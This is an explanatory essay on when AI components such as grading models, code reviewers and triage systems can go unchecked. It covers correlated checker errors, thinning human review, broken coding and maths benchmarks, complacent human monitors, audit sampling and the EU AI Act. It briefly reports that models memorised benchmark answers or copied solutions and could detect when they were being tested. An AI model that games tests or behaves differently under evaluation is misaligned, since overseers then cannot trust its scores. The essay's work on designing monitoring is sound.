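A second check is informative if it is more likely to approve a mark when the mark is right than when it is wrong. The ratio of these two probabilities measures how informative it is. The driver who compares her gauge with a belief she took from it approves every reading, so her ratio is 1. If two graders are each wrong 5% of the time and their errors are independent, the ratio is 0.95/0.05, or 19. If their error rates stay the same but the second grader repeats 60% of the first's errors, the ratio is about 0.98/0.60, or 1.6.

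The odds that the first grader's mark is right are 19 to 1 before any second check. Approval from an independent grader raises them to 361 to 1, but approval from the grader that repeats 60% of the first grader's errors raises them only to 31 to 1.

A less accurate check can therefore be more useful if it works differently. The developer could write an ordinary program that finds the number of days in an answer and compares it with the policy. Suppose the program is wrong on 15% of answers because it mishandles some customers' questions, and its mistakes are unrelated to the grading model's. The program and the grading model will then both be wrong on 75 answers a day, compared with 300 for the two models. But they will disagree on 1,850 answers, compared with 400, and somebody or something has to settle those.

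To find out how many errors two graders share, the developer needs to see how the second marks answers that she knows the first marked wrongly, because their rate of agreement alone won't tell her. If the first grader's error rate is 5%, her colleague would have to mark about 2,000 answers to find 100 of its errors, which would take ten days. If the second grader repeated 60 of them, she would estimate that it shares 60% of the first grader's errors, give or take about ten points.

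Writing 100 wrong answers and seeing which ones each grader passes would be quicker, but obvious mistakes would make both graders look better than they are. In the Colombian law study, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, often because it was attractive. The wrong answers should therefore resemble those the grading model has passed before.

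## What has happened where AI components went unchecked?

The developer's grading model is an invented example, but companies already rely on much AI output that people check lightly or not at all. The best records come from software development, because the logs show who wrote each change and who approved it. Developers usually propose a change as a pull request, which colleagues can comment on and approve before someone merges it into the shared code.

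### How much AI-written code do people still review?

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Anthropic makes Claude, so it is reporting on its own product. The figure is a share of lines of code, and Anthropic considers it conservative, partly because its method for tracing code to Claude misses some of what Claude wrote.

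Code can still be checked when AI writes a high share of it. Anthropic's engineers direct and review Claude's work, but the company says that human review has become a bottleneck. A Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change as well. Anthropic tested this reviewer on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. That is a real gain, since the engineers had missed all of those bugs, but the rest would still have got through. To judge the reviewer, we would also need to know how many sound changes it would have flagged.

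*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is an outside study of a mid-sized software firm, based on records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The firm met the goal in the tenth month, by which time it was labelling about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored. There were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many reviewers.

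The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share in which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The total number of pull requests also grew. For every 100 in early 2025, there were 310 at the end, and the number with no human reviewer rose ninefold, from 11 to about 99.

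There was more code than people could read, but reviewers don't seem to have singled out AI-written changes for lighter treatment. A study by He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. AI-authored requests were about as likely as the others to get a human review, drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to merge after the first review.

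Evidence from other projects is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, mostly prominent AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no trace of AI, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those that did. The gap disappears when the analysis weights results by contributor, so it may have more to do with who submits the code than with AI. Review was much rarer for contributors labelled "fleet operators", presumably people who run many AI agents at once. In repositories that stayed active throughout, the share of fleet operators' pull requests that people reviewed fell from about 50% in early 2024 to about 40%.

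*On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that in open-source projects, most pull requests by a person working with an AI closed without any explicit review. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) finds that pull requests from four of the five agents it studied received more comments on average than human ones, although they merged faster. Both findings can be true because a few long discussions can raise the average even if most pull requests get no attention.

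### What flat revert rates can and can't show

If thinner review were letting bad code through, we might expect more reverts, which are pull requests that undo earlier changes. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. In the week or two after merging an AI-authored change, developers were no more likely to start a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems right.

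The share of pull requests that the company merged is less informative, because reviewers decide what to merge, and a team that stopped reading the code could merge every one. The merged share fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat, though the unmerged share rose from 9% to 15%.

Reverts depend on someone noticing a fault. If f is the share of changes that are faulty and d is the probability that someone notices a faulty change and reverts it, then

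revert rate = f × d.

Suppose that 4% of changes are faulty and people revert half of them, so the revert rate is 2%. If the faulty share rises to 6% and people revert only a third of them, the rate is still 2%. We therefore can't tell from a flat revert rate whether quality stayed the same or fell along with people's ability to notice faults.

How far d could fall depends on the kind of fault. If a change takes the website down, customers will complain whether or not anyone reviewed it. If a change rounds every refund down by a penny, it could go unnoticed for years. The flat rate is good evidence about the first kind of fault but weak evidence about the second. Because wrong marks don't cause crashes, the second kind is the one the developer has to worry about.

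He and colleagues add that the company may have applied its AI label mainly to safer changes, and that reverts don't capture maintainability problems. They also found that bug-fix pull requests per developer had grown 2.6 times by April 2026, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. They can't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones.

### Automatic graders that were wrong for months

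Some projects merge changes without review, though this is a minority practice in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026). These projects skip review for 69% of agents' pull requests that concern tests but only 25% of those that fix bugs, which suggests that they choose by perceived risk. Tests are programs that check whether other code works. A bad test can repeatedly approve faulty code or reject good code, even though tests look harmless because customers never run them. This happened in several benchmarks, the standard sets of problems that people use to compare AI models.

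SWE-bench Verified gives a model a real program and a description of a fault in it, then runs hidden tests to check whether the model has fixed the fault. These tests are ordinary programs, but like a grading model, they mark large numbers of answers that nobody reads. Before OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024, three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems, and 500 were kept.

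OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that one of its models had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one case, the tests required a function with a specific name that the problem description never mentioned. The audited problems were among the hardest, so that rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, but the roughly 82 flawed problems make up about 16% of its 500 problems.

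These faults remained for 18 months. OpenAI became suspicious after the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. There were also signs that models had seen the answers in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and its reasoning on one of them drew on memorised release notes for the real fix. So the tests were failing correct solutions and passing models that had memorised what the tests required.

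A wrongly rejected solution is hard to spot because it looks like a model's failure. A model that solves 20% of the 500 problems fails 400, and the flawed problems can account for at most a fifth of those failures. If a model solves 80.9%, it fails only about 95, and the flawed problems could account for most of them. The faults therefore mattered most, and were easiest to notice, once models solved most of the problems.

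OpenAI then recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, after checking whether models had memorised the solutions and finding this much rarer than before. It did not thoroughly audit the tests until later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. A review of the flagged tasks by AI agents and a researcher judged 200 broken (27.4% of all public tasks), and a separate review by engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). Both figures may be too low, because neither review covered tasks that the filter had missed. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

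By then the best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The higher score is itself suspicious. It means solving 587 tasks, but if 249 tasks were broken, only 482 were sound, so the best model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. It may have passed some honestly by guessing what an unclear description meant, but some of the tests were so weak that incomplete fixes passed. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the whole set, found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable and states that a report to the maintainers got no reply.

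FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, had similar trouble even though expert mathematicians had written and vetted it. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that in January 2026 Epoch fixed two faulty problems in the hardest tier. One had a faulty grader, and five model versions turned out to have answered it correctly. In May, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all the problems. The corrected set came out in June and, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), addressed errors in 42% of problems, correcting 135 and removing 12.

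| Benchmark | Share with faults | How long they stood | What exposed them |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | At least 16% | 18 months | Scores levelled off, and a model solved "impossible" problems |
| SWE-bench Pro | 27–34% | At least eight months | A follow-up audit by AI agents and engineers |
| FrontierMath | 42% | Up to about 18 months | An AI-assisted review, which people then checked |

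The damage depended on what people used the scores for. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) says that every model scored higher on the corrected FrontierMath but that the rankings were similar, as we would expect if the faulty problems had lowered all the models' scores to a similar degree. People who had used the old version to choose between models were therefore probably not misled much, but those who had used it to judge how much mathematics AI could do would have underestimated it.

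The reviewers who vetted SWE-bench Verified in 2024 were not obviously careless. They read each problem and its tests, but it is hard to foresee every correct solution that a test might reject. The fault is much easier to see when you have a rejected solution in front of you. This is a reason to check some of a grader's marks once it is in use, even if experts approved it beforehand. With 16% of the problems faulty, someone who examined the rejected solutions to 20 randomly chosen problems would have had a 97% chance of including at least one faulty problem.

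### Wrong conclusions from model-made labels

Social scientists now use language models to label texts, for example as economically right-wing or not in the case of passages from party manifestos. They then use the labels to test hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos are more right-wing on economics than Labour ones. Their position is similar to the developer's, because nobody reads most of the labels and the conclusion depends on comparing two groups.

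In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often labels from language models lead to wrong conclusions. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 published studies with 18 models, and used the resulting 13 million labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. They counted a conclusion as wrong if it differed from the one the reference labels supported. The best models led to wrong conclusions for about 31% of hypotheses, and the smallest for half. The rate also varied by task, from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for classifying ideology with some models.

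The most common mistake was to miss a real difference between groups. Even when a model errs at the same rates in both groups, the measured gap is smaller than the true one, as with the developer's two versions, and a small gap may become indistinguishable from random variation. More accurate labels help, but in Baumann and colleagues' analysis, a model's accuracy on the task accounted for only 8% of the explained variation in risk. The nature of the task accounted for 21%, and the wording of the instructions for less than 1%.

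The 31% figure should be read with caution. Errors were most common, at nearly 70%, when a result was close to the conventional threshold for statistical significance, where almost identical evidence can lead to opposite conclusions. The reference labels may also contain mistakes, and newer models may do better. The study shows what would happen if researchers relied on labels from language models, but it does not measure how many published findings are false. Still, researchers have had little encouragement to check these labels. Of 93 papers on the method that Baumann and colleagues reviewed, 85 recommended using language models for labelling, and 48 of those did not address validating the model.

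A small number of human labels gave better protection against false discoveries than a very large number of model labels. With 100 human labels alone, the false positive rate was about 10%, compared with 30–40% when researchers mixed human and model labels without correcting for the model's errors. Statistical corrections brought false positives down to the expected level but raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points, since removing bias can leave an estimate too uncertain to show an effect.

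Baumann and colleagues also show that a researcher who wanted to cheat could have found a "significant" effect for 94.4% of the hypotheses where there was none, by choosing among their models and a few rewordings of the instructions. The developer could do something similar without meaning to. If she tries five sets of grading instructions and keeps the one that scores her favourite version highest, the marks are no longer good evidence that that version is better.

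### Does a human reviewer count as monitoring?

A company can have a person approve each change and still lack monitoring. Monitoring means staying sensitive to signs of error, and an approval doesn't show whether the person was. At the company that He and colleagues studied, people approved about half of all pull requests without writing a comment. Some of them will have read the code closely and found nothing wrong, while others may just have clicked the button. The typical reviewer kept commenting in about three reviews a month while their silent approvals roughly doubled, so it is hard to believe that they read everything as carefully as before.

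Psychologists studied this problem in aviation long before AI could write code. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simulator in four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while a program monitored the system for malfunctions, and they had to step in when it missed one. The program caught a constant share of the malfunctions for some people, while for others the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant program were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people with the alternating one. But people caught the failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task, regardless of how reliable the program was.

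*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) gives more detail about a similar experiment with 24 adults. There were 16 malfunctions every ten minutes, of which the program caught either 14 or 9. After 40 minutes, people whose program varied in how many it caught were noticing more than 80% of the malfunctions it missed, while detection stayed low among those whose program was constant. When the program was constant, it made no significant difference whether it caught 14 or 9, so people seem to have relaxed because the program was steady rather than because it was good. Someone who reviews a grading model with a stable error rate while also doing other work may miss its errors for the same reason.

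Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki object that a missed failure proves complacency only if the operator looked at the automated system less often than she should have. Someone with three tasks can't watch one of them constantly. In the 1992 experiment, an uncorrected malfunction lasted only ten seconds. A person who glanced at the gauges every 20 seconds would have missed about half of these malfunctions, and she may not have been able to look more often if the other tasks needed the rest of her attention. The participants had also been told to focus on steering and fuel, although they knew the program was imperfect and that they had to supervise it.

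The group with the varying program had the same tasks and noticed far more failures, with no significant difference in how well it did the other tasks. This suggests that the constant group could have looked more often without doing worse on its other tasks. But with so few participants, a real decline in performance on those tasks could easily have gone undetected.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* tries to determine whether people become complacent about automation by calculating how often they should check it. In its model, the best strategy is the same however reliable the automation is. Applied to earlier data, the model showed that people monitored less efficiently when the automation's reliability was high and constant. But people can monitor inefficiently by checking too often as well as too seldom, so this result doesn't by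 itself show complacency.

Whether the operator was complacent matters for assigning blame, but much less for deciding whether to rely on the result. Suppose a reviewer has time to read only one in four changes properly and divides her time as sensibly as anyone could. She isn't complacent, but most of the changes she approves have still had no real check.

We can roughly estimate how much her review reduces the share of faulty changes. Suppose that 5% of all changes are faulty, and that she reads a quarter of the changes, notices 80% of the faults in those, and approves everything else. She then catches 20% of the faulty changes, and about 4% of the changes she approves are faulty. If she read every change with the same care, that figure would be about 1%. The log would show a human reviewer for every change in both cases.

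The experiments on automation measured how many failures people caught. Most figures on code review measure activity, such as approvals, comments and delays, which is a poor substitute. A company could test whether its reviewers are monitoring by adding a few known faults to the changes they read and counting how many they find.

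## When may a developer leave an AI component unmonitored?

Checking an AI component's outputs costs money, and so do the errors that nobody catches. To compare the two, let e be the share of outputs that are wrong, d the probability that a check catches a wrong one, L the loss from an error that gets through, and c the cost of a check. Without checks, the developer expects to lose eL on each output. With them, she pays c and still loses e(1 − d)L on the errors that the checks miss. So checking pays when

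e × d × L > c.

Suppose that 1% of outputs are wrong and that a check costs 50 cents and catches 80% of errors. Checking then saves money if an error costs more than $0.50 / (0.01 × 0.8) = $62.50. At $62.50 per error, a company with 10,000 outputs a day would spend $5,000 a day on checks to catch 80 errors that would have cost it $5,000.

False alarms raise the loss above which checking pays. If the checker also flags 2% of the correct outputs and each false alarm costs $5 to sort out, each check costs about 10 cents more, and checking pays only for losses above about $75.

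The rule works best when the developer applies it to each kind of output separately. Her grading model is wrong on 35% of refund calculations but only 5% of policy questions, or 8% overall. If a wrong mark costs $5, checking all 10,000 marks would cost $5,000 and save $3,200. Checking only the 1,000 refund marks would cost $500 and save $1,400.

### What the rule leaves out

The developer may not know the error rate. A run of 300 checks that finds no errors is compatible with any rate up to about 1%. If the true rate is 1%, checking is worthwhile when an error costs more than $62.50, but if it is 0.1%, only when an error costs more than $625. For an error that costs $200, the decision therefore depends on which rate is right. Further checks would help her find out, and the rule doesn't count that benefit. She therefore has reason to check more than the rule recommends at first, and to cut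 back once the rate is clear.

The rule also treats errors as if they arrived separately. One model might get 1% of its outputs wrong every day, while another works perfectly for 99 days and then gets everything wrong for a day. Their average error rates are the same, and if an error costs $60, a developer following the rule would check neither. But the first model costs the company $6,000 a day, while the second costs nothing for 99 days and then $600,000 in one day, which could bankrupt a small company. The second model's failure is also much easier to guard against, because someone reading ten outputs each morning, at a cost of $5 a day, would almost certainly notice it. So when errors come together, a developer has more reason to check a few outputs regularly and less reason to check them all.

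A checker also catches fewer errors when it tends to make the same ones as the component. If a second grader repeats 60% of the first one's errors, d is only 0.4, however accurate the second grader is overall.

Finally, the rule assumes that we can put a price on the harm. That is reasonable for a wrong refund, since the company can pay the customer the difference, but harder to defend for an injury. If nobody can undo the harm, finding the error a day later protects only the next person. An average loss also doesn't show who bears it, and small savings on a million other orders don't make up for one customer's burned kitchen.

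### What an audit sample can detect

The developer can detect many changes in the error rate cheaply by having a colleague check a random sample of outputs each day. Suppose a component normally gets 1% of its marks wrong. The colleague checks 60 random marks a day and raises an alarm if three or more are wrong. If the probability of an error is q, the probability of an alarm is

1 − (1 − q)^60 − 60q(1 − q)^59 − 1,770q²(1 − q)^58,

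where the three subtracted terms are the probabilities of finding no errors, one and two. While the error rate stays at 1%, there is a false alarm on about 2% of days, or eight days a year. If the rate jumps to 5%, the colleague catches it on about 58% of days, and within three days about 93% of the time. This costs $30 a day at 50 cents a check.

Changing the number of errors that sets off the alarm trades false alarms against speed.

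| Errors that set off the alarm | False alarms, as a share of days | Jump to 5% caught on the first day | Jump to 5% caught within three days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 12% | 81% | 99% |
| 3 or more | 2% | 58% | 93% |
| 4 or more | 0.3% | 35% | 73% |

The right alarm threshold depends on the component's normal error rate. The grading model usually gets 8% of its marks wrong, so an alarm set at three errors would go off most days and her colleague would soon ignore it.

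An audit has one advantage over a test. Models can often detect when they are being tested, but if the colleague picks the marks at random after the model has produced them, the model has no way to do better on those marks than on the rest.

Several kinds of failure would still get past this audit:

- A rare error. If the model passes one dangerous answer a day out of 10,000, the chance that it is in the day's sample is 0.6%. On average it would take 167 days to turn up.
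- A fault in a small group. Suppose 200 of the day's marks concern recalled products and all of them become wrong. The overall error rate rises only to about 3%, which sets off the alarm on about 27% of days. If the colleague always included ten marks from this group, he would see the fault on the first day.
- A small change. If the error rate doubles to 2%, the alarm goes off on about 12% of days, and each alarm looks like a false one. A running total shows the change better, since a month's sample of 1,800 marks would contain about 36 errors instead of 18.
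- An error that the colleague doesn't recognise. If he notices only half of them, a jump from 1% to 5% looks to him like a jump from 0.5% to 2.5%, and he catches it on 19% of days instead of 58%.

Even a successful audit detects a problem late. When the error rate jumps to 5%, the alarm takes an average of 1.7 days to go off, and by then the model has produced about 860 wrong marks. This may not matter if the marks are only used to compute an average that the developer can recalculate, but it matters a great deal if each wrong mark has already led to somebody receiving a dangerous answer.

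### Correcting an average with a few human marks

The colleague's marks can also make the average more accurate. The developer could subtract from it the average amount by which the model's marks exceed the colleague's on the answers both have marked. This is the simplest case of the method in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023), which combines a small set of real measurements with a model's predictions. The method gives valid confidence intervals without any assumptions about the model, and better predictions make the intervals narrower.

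For an average, we can write the estimate as

H + λ(M − S),

where H is the share of the sample that the colleague marks right, S is the share of the same sample that the model marks right, and M is the share of all the other answers that the model marks right. The number λ sets how much weight the model gets.

Suppose the colleague marks 200 of version B's answers and passes 77% of them. The model passes 81% of those 200 and 81.8% of the other 4,800. The sample was apparently a little harder than the rest, so the colleague's 77% is probably a little low. With λ = 1, the developer adds the 0.8-point difference to 77% and estimates 77.8%. With λ = 0, the developer ignores the model and keeps 77%.

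A biased model doesn't bias the estimate, because the colleague's sample is random. M and S are therefore equal on average, so the term in brackets averages zero even if the model is far too lenient. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that this holds for any fixed λ, and that with a suitable λ the estimate is at least as precise as one from human marks alone. A useless model would get a λ near zero and so have little effect on the estimate.

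For version B, with the error rates from the earlier example, 200 human marks alone give a margin of about ±5.7 percentage points. Adding the model's marks with λ = 1 reduces this to ±4.8, and the best λ, about 0.66, reduces it to ±4.5. But the developer has to choose between two versions, and with 200 human marks for each, the margin on the gap is nearly six points, while version A's true lead is two. To bring the margin down to two points, the colleague would have to mark about 1,700 answers from each version, which would take him 17 days, or 32 without the model. If two points aren't worth 17 days of his time, the developer can ship either version without losing much.

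The method fails if the sample isn't random. If the colleague picks answers that look suspicious, S will differ from M for reasons other than chance, and the correction can make the estimate worse. His marks must also come from the same period as the model's, since last month's marks can't correct for this month's drift.

### Can a model replace the people who label?

If human marks are so expensive, a developer may want a model to produce those as well. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test for when this is justified. Several people and the model label the same modest set of examples. The test leaves out one person at a time and compares how well the model and that person agree with the remaining people. If the model does about as well or better in enough of these comparisons, it can take over the labelling. Calderon and colleagues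 found that models could sometimes replace people. Closed models such as GPT-4o did better than the open ones they examined, and the quality of a judge varied with the prompting technique.

The original test needs the same people to label every example, which is awkward for a company that uses whichever labellers are available. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a random set of examples, picks a few human labels for each, and replaces one of them with the model's label. The model passes if agreement among the mixed labels is lower than agreement among the all-human labels by no more than a margin fixed in advance. About 100 examples are often enough.

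Both tests use agreement among people as the standard, which is sensible when there is no better one, such as when judging whether a reply sounds polite. But suppose three employees all believe that customers have 30 days to return a coat, when the policy now allows only 14. A model that answers 30 will pass more easily than one that correctly answers 14.

A hundred examples also can't show much about rare errors, and the result describes the model only as it was on the day of the test. The test is therefore a form of vetting, and the developer would still need to audit a sample afterwards. She shouldn't use the test to replace her colleague in that audit, because correcting one model's marks with another's would only measure how far the two models differ.

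### Do higher stakes require more evidence?

Schmidt and Blatt both hold that when the stakes are higher, a person needs more evidence to have warrant for a belief. On another view, she needs more evidence before acting on the belief, but not to have warrant for it.

Felix Bräuer's *Looking beyond reductionism and anti-reductionism*, published in *Episteme*, supports the first view. He points out that someone who asks a stranger for the time seems to face a lower epistemic standard than a surgeon who consults a colleague before a dangerous operation. It seems that we may simply believe the stranger, which fits anti-reductionism, but that the surgeon ought to have positive reasons to believe her colleague, which fits reductionism. If the risk determines which standard applies, each side may have been generalising from the cases that suit its view.

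This view has some merit. It sounds odd for the surgeon to say, "I know that the patient isn't allergic to the drug, but I'd better check before I give it to him," because if she knew, the check would seem to have no purpose.

But the first view has strange consequences. Suppose a medical student standing beside the surgeon hears the same colleague say that the patient has no allergy, and nothing depends on what the student believes. On the first view, the student may know that the patient has no allergy while the surgeon doesn't, although they have the same evidence. The surgeon could even come to know it by cancelling the operation. A defender can reply that calling something knowledge means that the question is closed, and that a question can naturally be closed for one person and open for another. I find it more convincing to say that both have the same grounds for belief, but only the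 surgeon is about to give the patient an injection.

Much of this dispute stops mattering to the developer once she has an error rate. She can be 92% confident in a mark and set a separate threshold for each use. That confidence may be enough to include the mark in the average but not to block a dangerous answer. If she held the first view, she would say that her warrant for believing the mark varies with its use, but she would build the same pipeline. Either way, the program should pass on the error rate with the mark. Otherwise, a mark of "right" from a step where errors do little harm may end up controlling a step where they do serious harm.

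The first view seems more useful when the developer has no error rate. If she has read a few outputs of an untested model and found them sensible, she has a little evidence that it works. She can't decide whether that is enough by comparing a probability with a threshold, because she has no well-founded probability. Bräuer's contrast between the stranger and the surgeon is then a fair guide to how much testing she should do before leaving the model unmonitored. Even at low stakes, though, she needs some positive reason to trust the model, because the default of trusting strangers rests on facts about people.

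### When other people rely on the pipeline

The nurse who relies on a thermometer can decide how much risk to accept for one patient she can see, but the developer makes that decision for thousands of people who may not know that the pipeline contains a model.

So L has to include their losses as well as the company's. Suppose a wrong output costs the company $1 and a customer $100, and a check that catches 80% of errors costs 50 cents. If 1% of outputs are wrong, the check saves the company less than a cent on average, so a developer who counts only the company's money won't buy it. If she counts the customer's loss too, the check saves 81 cents and is worth buying.

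The developer also can't assume that users will monitor the component. Each user sees one output, has no log to compare it with, and may reasonably expect the company to have checked. If she waits for complaints while users rely on her to have tested the product, nobody is looking for errors. On Goldberg's account of what people should have known, users' legitimate expectations can defeat her belief that the product works, even if she has received no complaints.

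The developer can meet people's reasonable expectations by auditing the component instead of reading everything it produces, or she can change what they expect by telling them the error rate. A warning that 8% of refund estimates are wrong helps a customer who can calculate the refund himself, but a similar warning does little for a patient who can't judge whether his own symptoms are urgent.

### What the EU AI Act requires

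The law requires monitoring for some systems. The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers, who develop a system and sell it or put it into service under their own name, and on deployers, who use it. A company that builds a system for its own use can be both. The three duties in the table apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk.

| Article | Duty | Whom it binds | Current date of application |
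|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use | Providers | 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III; 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I |
| 26 | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor its operation and report risks | Deployers | The same two dates |
| 72 | Collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime | Providers | 2 August 2026, the Act's general date |

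Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives education, recruitment and creditworthiness as examples of Annex III areas, and medical devices, toys and lifts as examples of Annex I products. The later dates come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

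The postponement doesn't mention Article 72, so its monitoring duty formally applies already. In practice the duty probably has little effect yet, because the rules that classify systems as high-risk and the requirements that the monitoring is supposed to check don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system, but not that they read each output. For some uses of remote biometric identification, it does require two people to confirm a match. It also requires providers to help overseers stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on the system, which the experiments on complacent reviewers illustrate. Article 26 requires deployers to keep logs for at least six months. An auditor can sample these logs, but the law doesn't ensure that anyone reads them carefully.

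Article 72 fits AI components better than the other two. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*, monitoring must be active, systematic and proportionate to the risk, and where relevant it must cover how the system interacts with other AI systems. A provider whose grader and monitor make the same mistakes would therefore have to examine the two together. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan.

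The Act also exempts high-risk systems that a company put into service before the relevant date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. (Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.) But a system can drift when its inputs change, even if its design stays the same. A recruitment model from 2027 could therefore become much less accurate by 2030 without coming under the Act.

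### Spelling, grading and triage

A developer may reasonably leave a component's outputs unread if she has tested it on the kinds of input it will receive, if checking any recognisable kind of output would cost more than it saves, and if an audit would reveal a change before it did serious, irreversible harm. She also has to meet any legal duty to monitor. How hard these conditions are to meet depends on the pipeline, as the following examples with invented figures show.

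Suppose a model corrects the spelling in customers' messages before an employee reads them. If 1% of its corrections are wrong and each error causes confusion that costs five cents, a 50-cent check saves 0.04 cents on average. Checking would have to be 1,250 times cheaper to be worthwhile. The employee also notices many of the errors as she reads, just as the nurse notices that a thermometer reading of 25 °C is wrong. The developer can test the model once, keep the original message one click away, and then leave the model unmonitored.

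Leaving a model that corrects typos unmonitored is not safe when the messages come from patients. Suppose a patient types "now chest pain", meaning that he has chest pain now, and the model changes it to "no chest pain". The result is fluent, so the reader has no reason to open the original. The model's error rate is the same as for other messages, but a single error could kill someone. The developer could have an ordinary program reject any correction that might add or remove a "no", or simply not correct these messages.

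The developer can leave most of the grading model's marks unread if the company uses them only to compare versions A and B. She needs people to mark a random sample of outputs from both versions, because the grading model may be more lenient with one of them, and she should keep the grading model itself unchanged. At 200 human marks a day, this costs $100 instead of $5,000. If she ships the worse version by mistake, she can replace it.

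The developer shouldn't use the same unread marks to decide which answers reach customers, because correcting the average doesn't correct individual marks. Answers about safety need a separate check before they go out. If the company sold the model to schools for grading exams, it would probably be a high-risk system under Annex III of the EU AI Act. Errors that balance out across a class would still matter to each student, who depends on her own mark.

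Medical triage is the hardest case to leave unmonitored. Suppose a model sorts 1,000 patients a day by their described symptoms and labels 900 of them non-urgent, but five of those 900 are urgent. A nurse's check costs $10 and catches 80% of such errors. By the rule, checking all 900 pays if a missed urgent case costs more than $2,250, and a missed heart attack costs far more. An audit sample wouldn't be enough, because finding the error the next day may be too late for the patient. The law also treats emergency triage as high-risk. Annex III lists it, so the high-risk rules would apply to such a system from 2 December 2027, while a system that is high-risk only as a medical device has until August 2028.

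The nurse would find only about one urgent case in every 225 patients she checks, so she may become complacent. The hospital should therefore test the 80% figure by planting made-up urgent cases.

There may also be nobody to check the model's decisions. If the clinic has no nurse at night, the alternative to unmonitored triage could be seeing patients in order of arrival, which delays urgent patients too. The developer might then let the model move patients up the queue but never tell them they can go home. Each patient it moves up makes the others wait a little longer, but a doctor still sees everyone, including the five whose symptoms the model misjudged.
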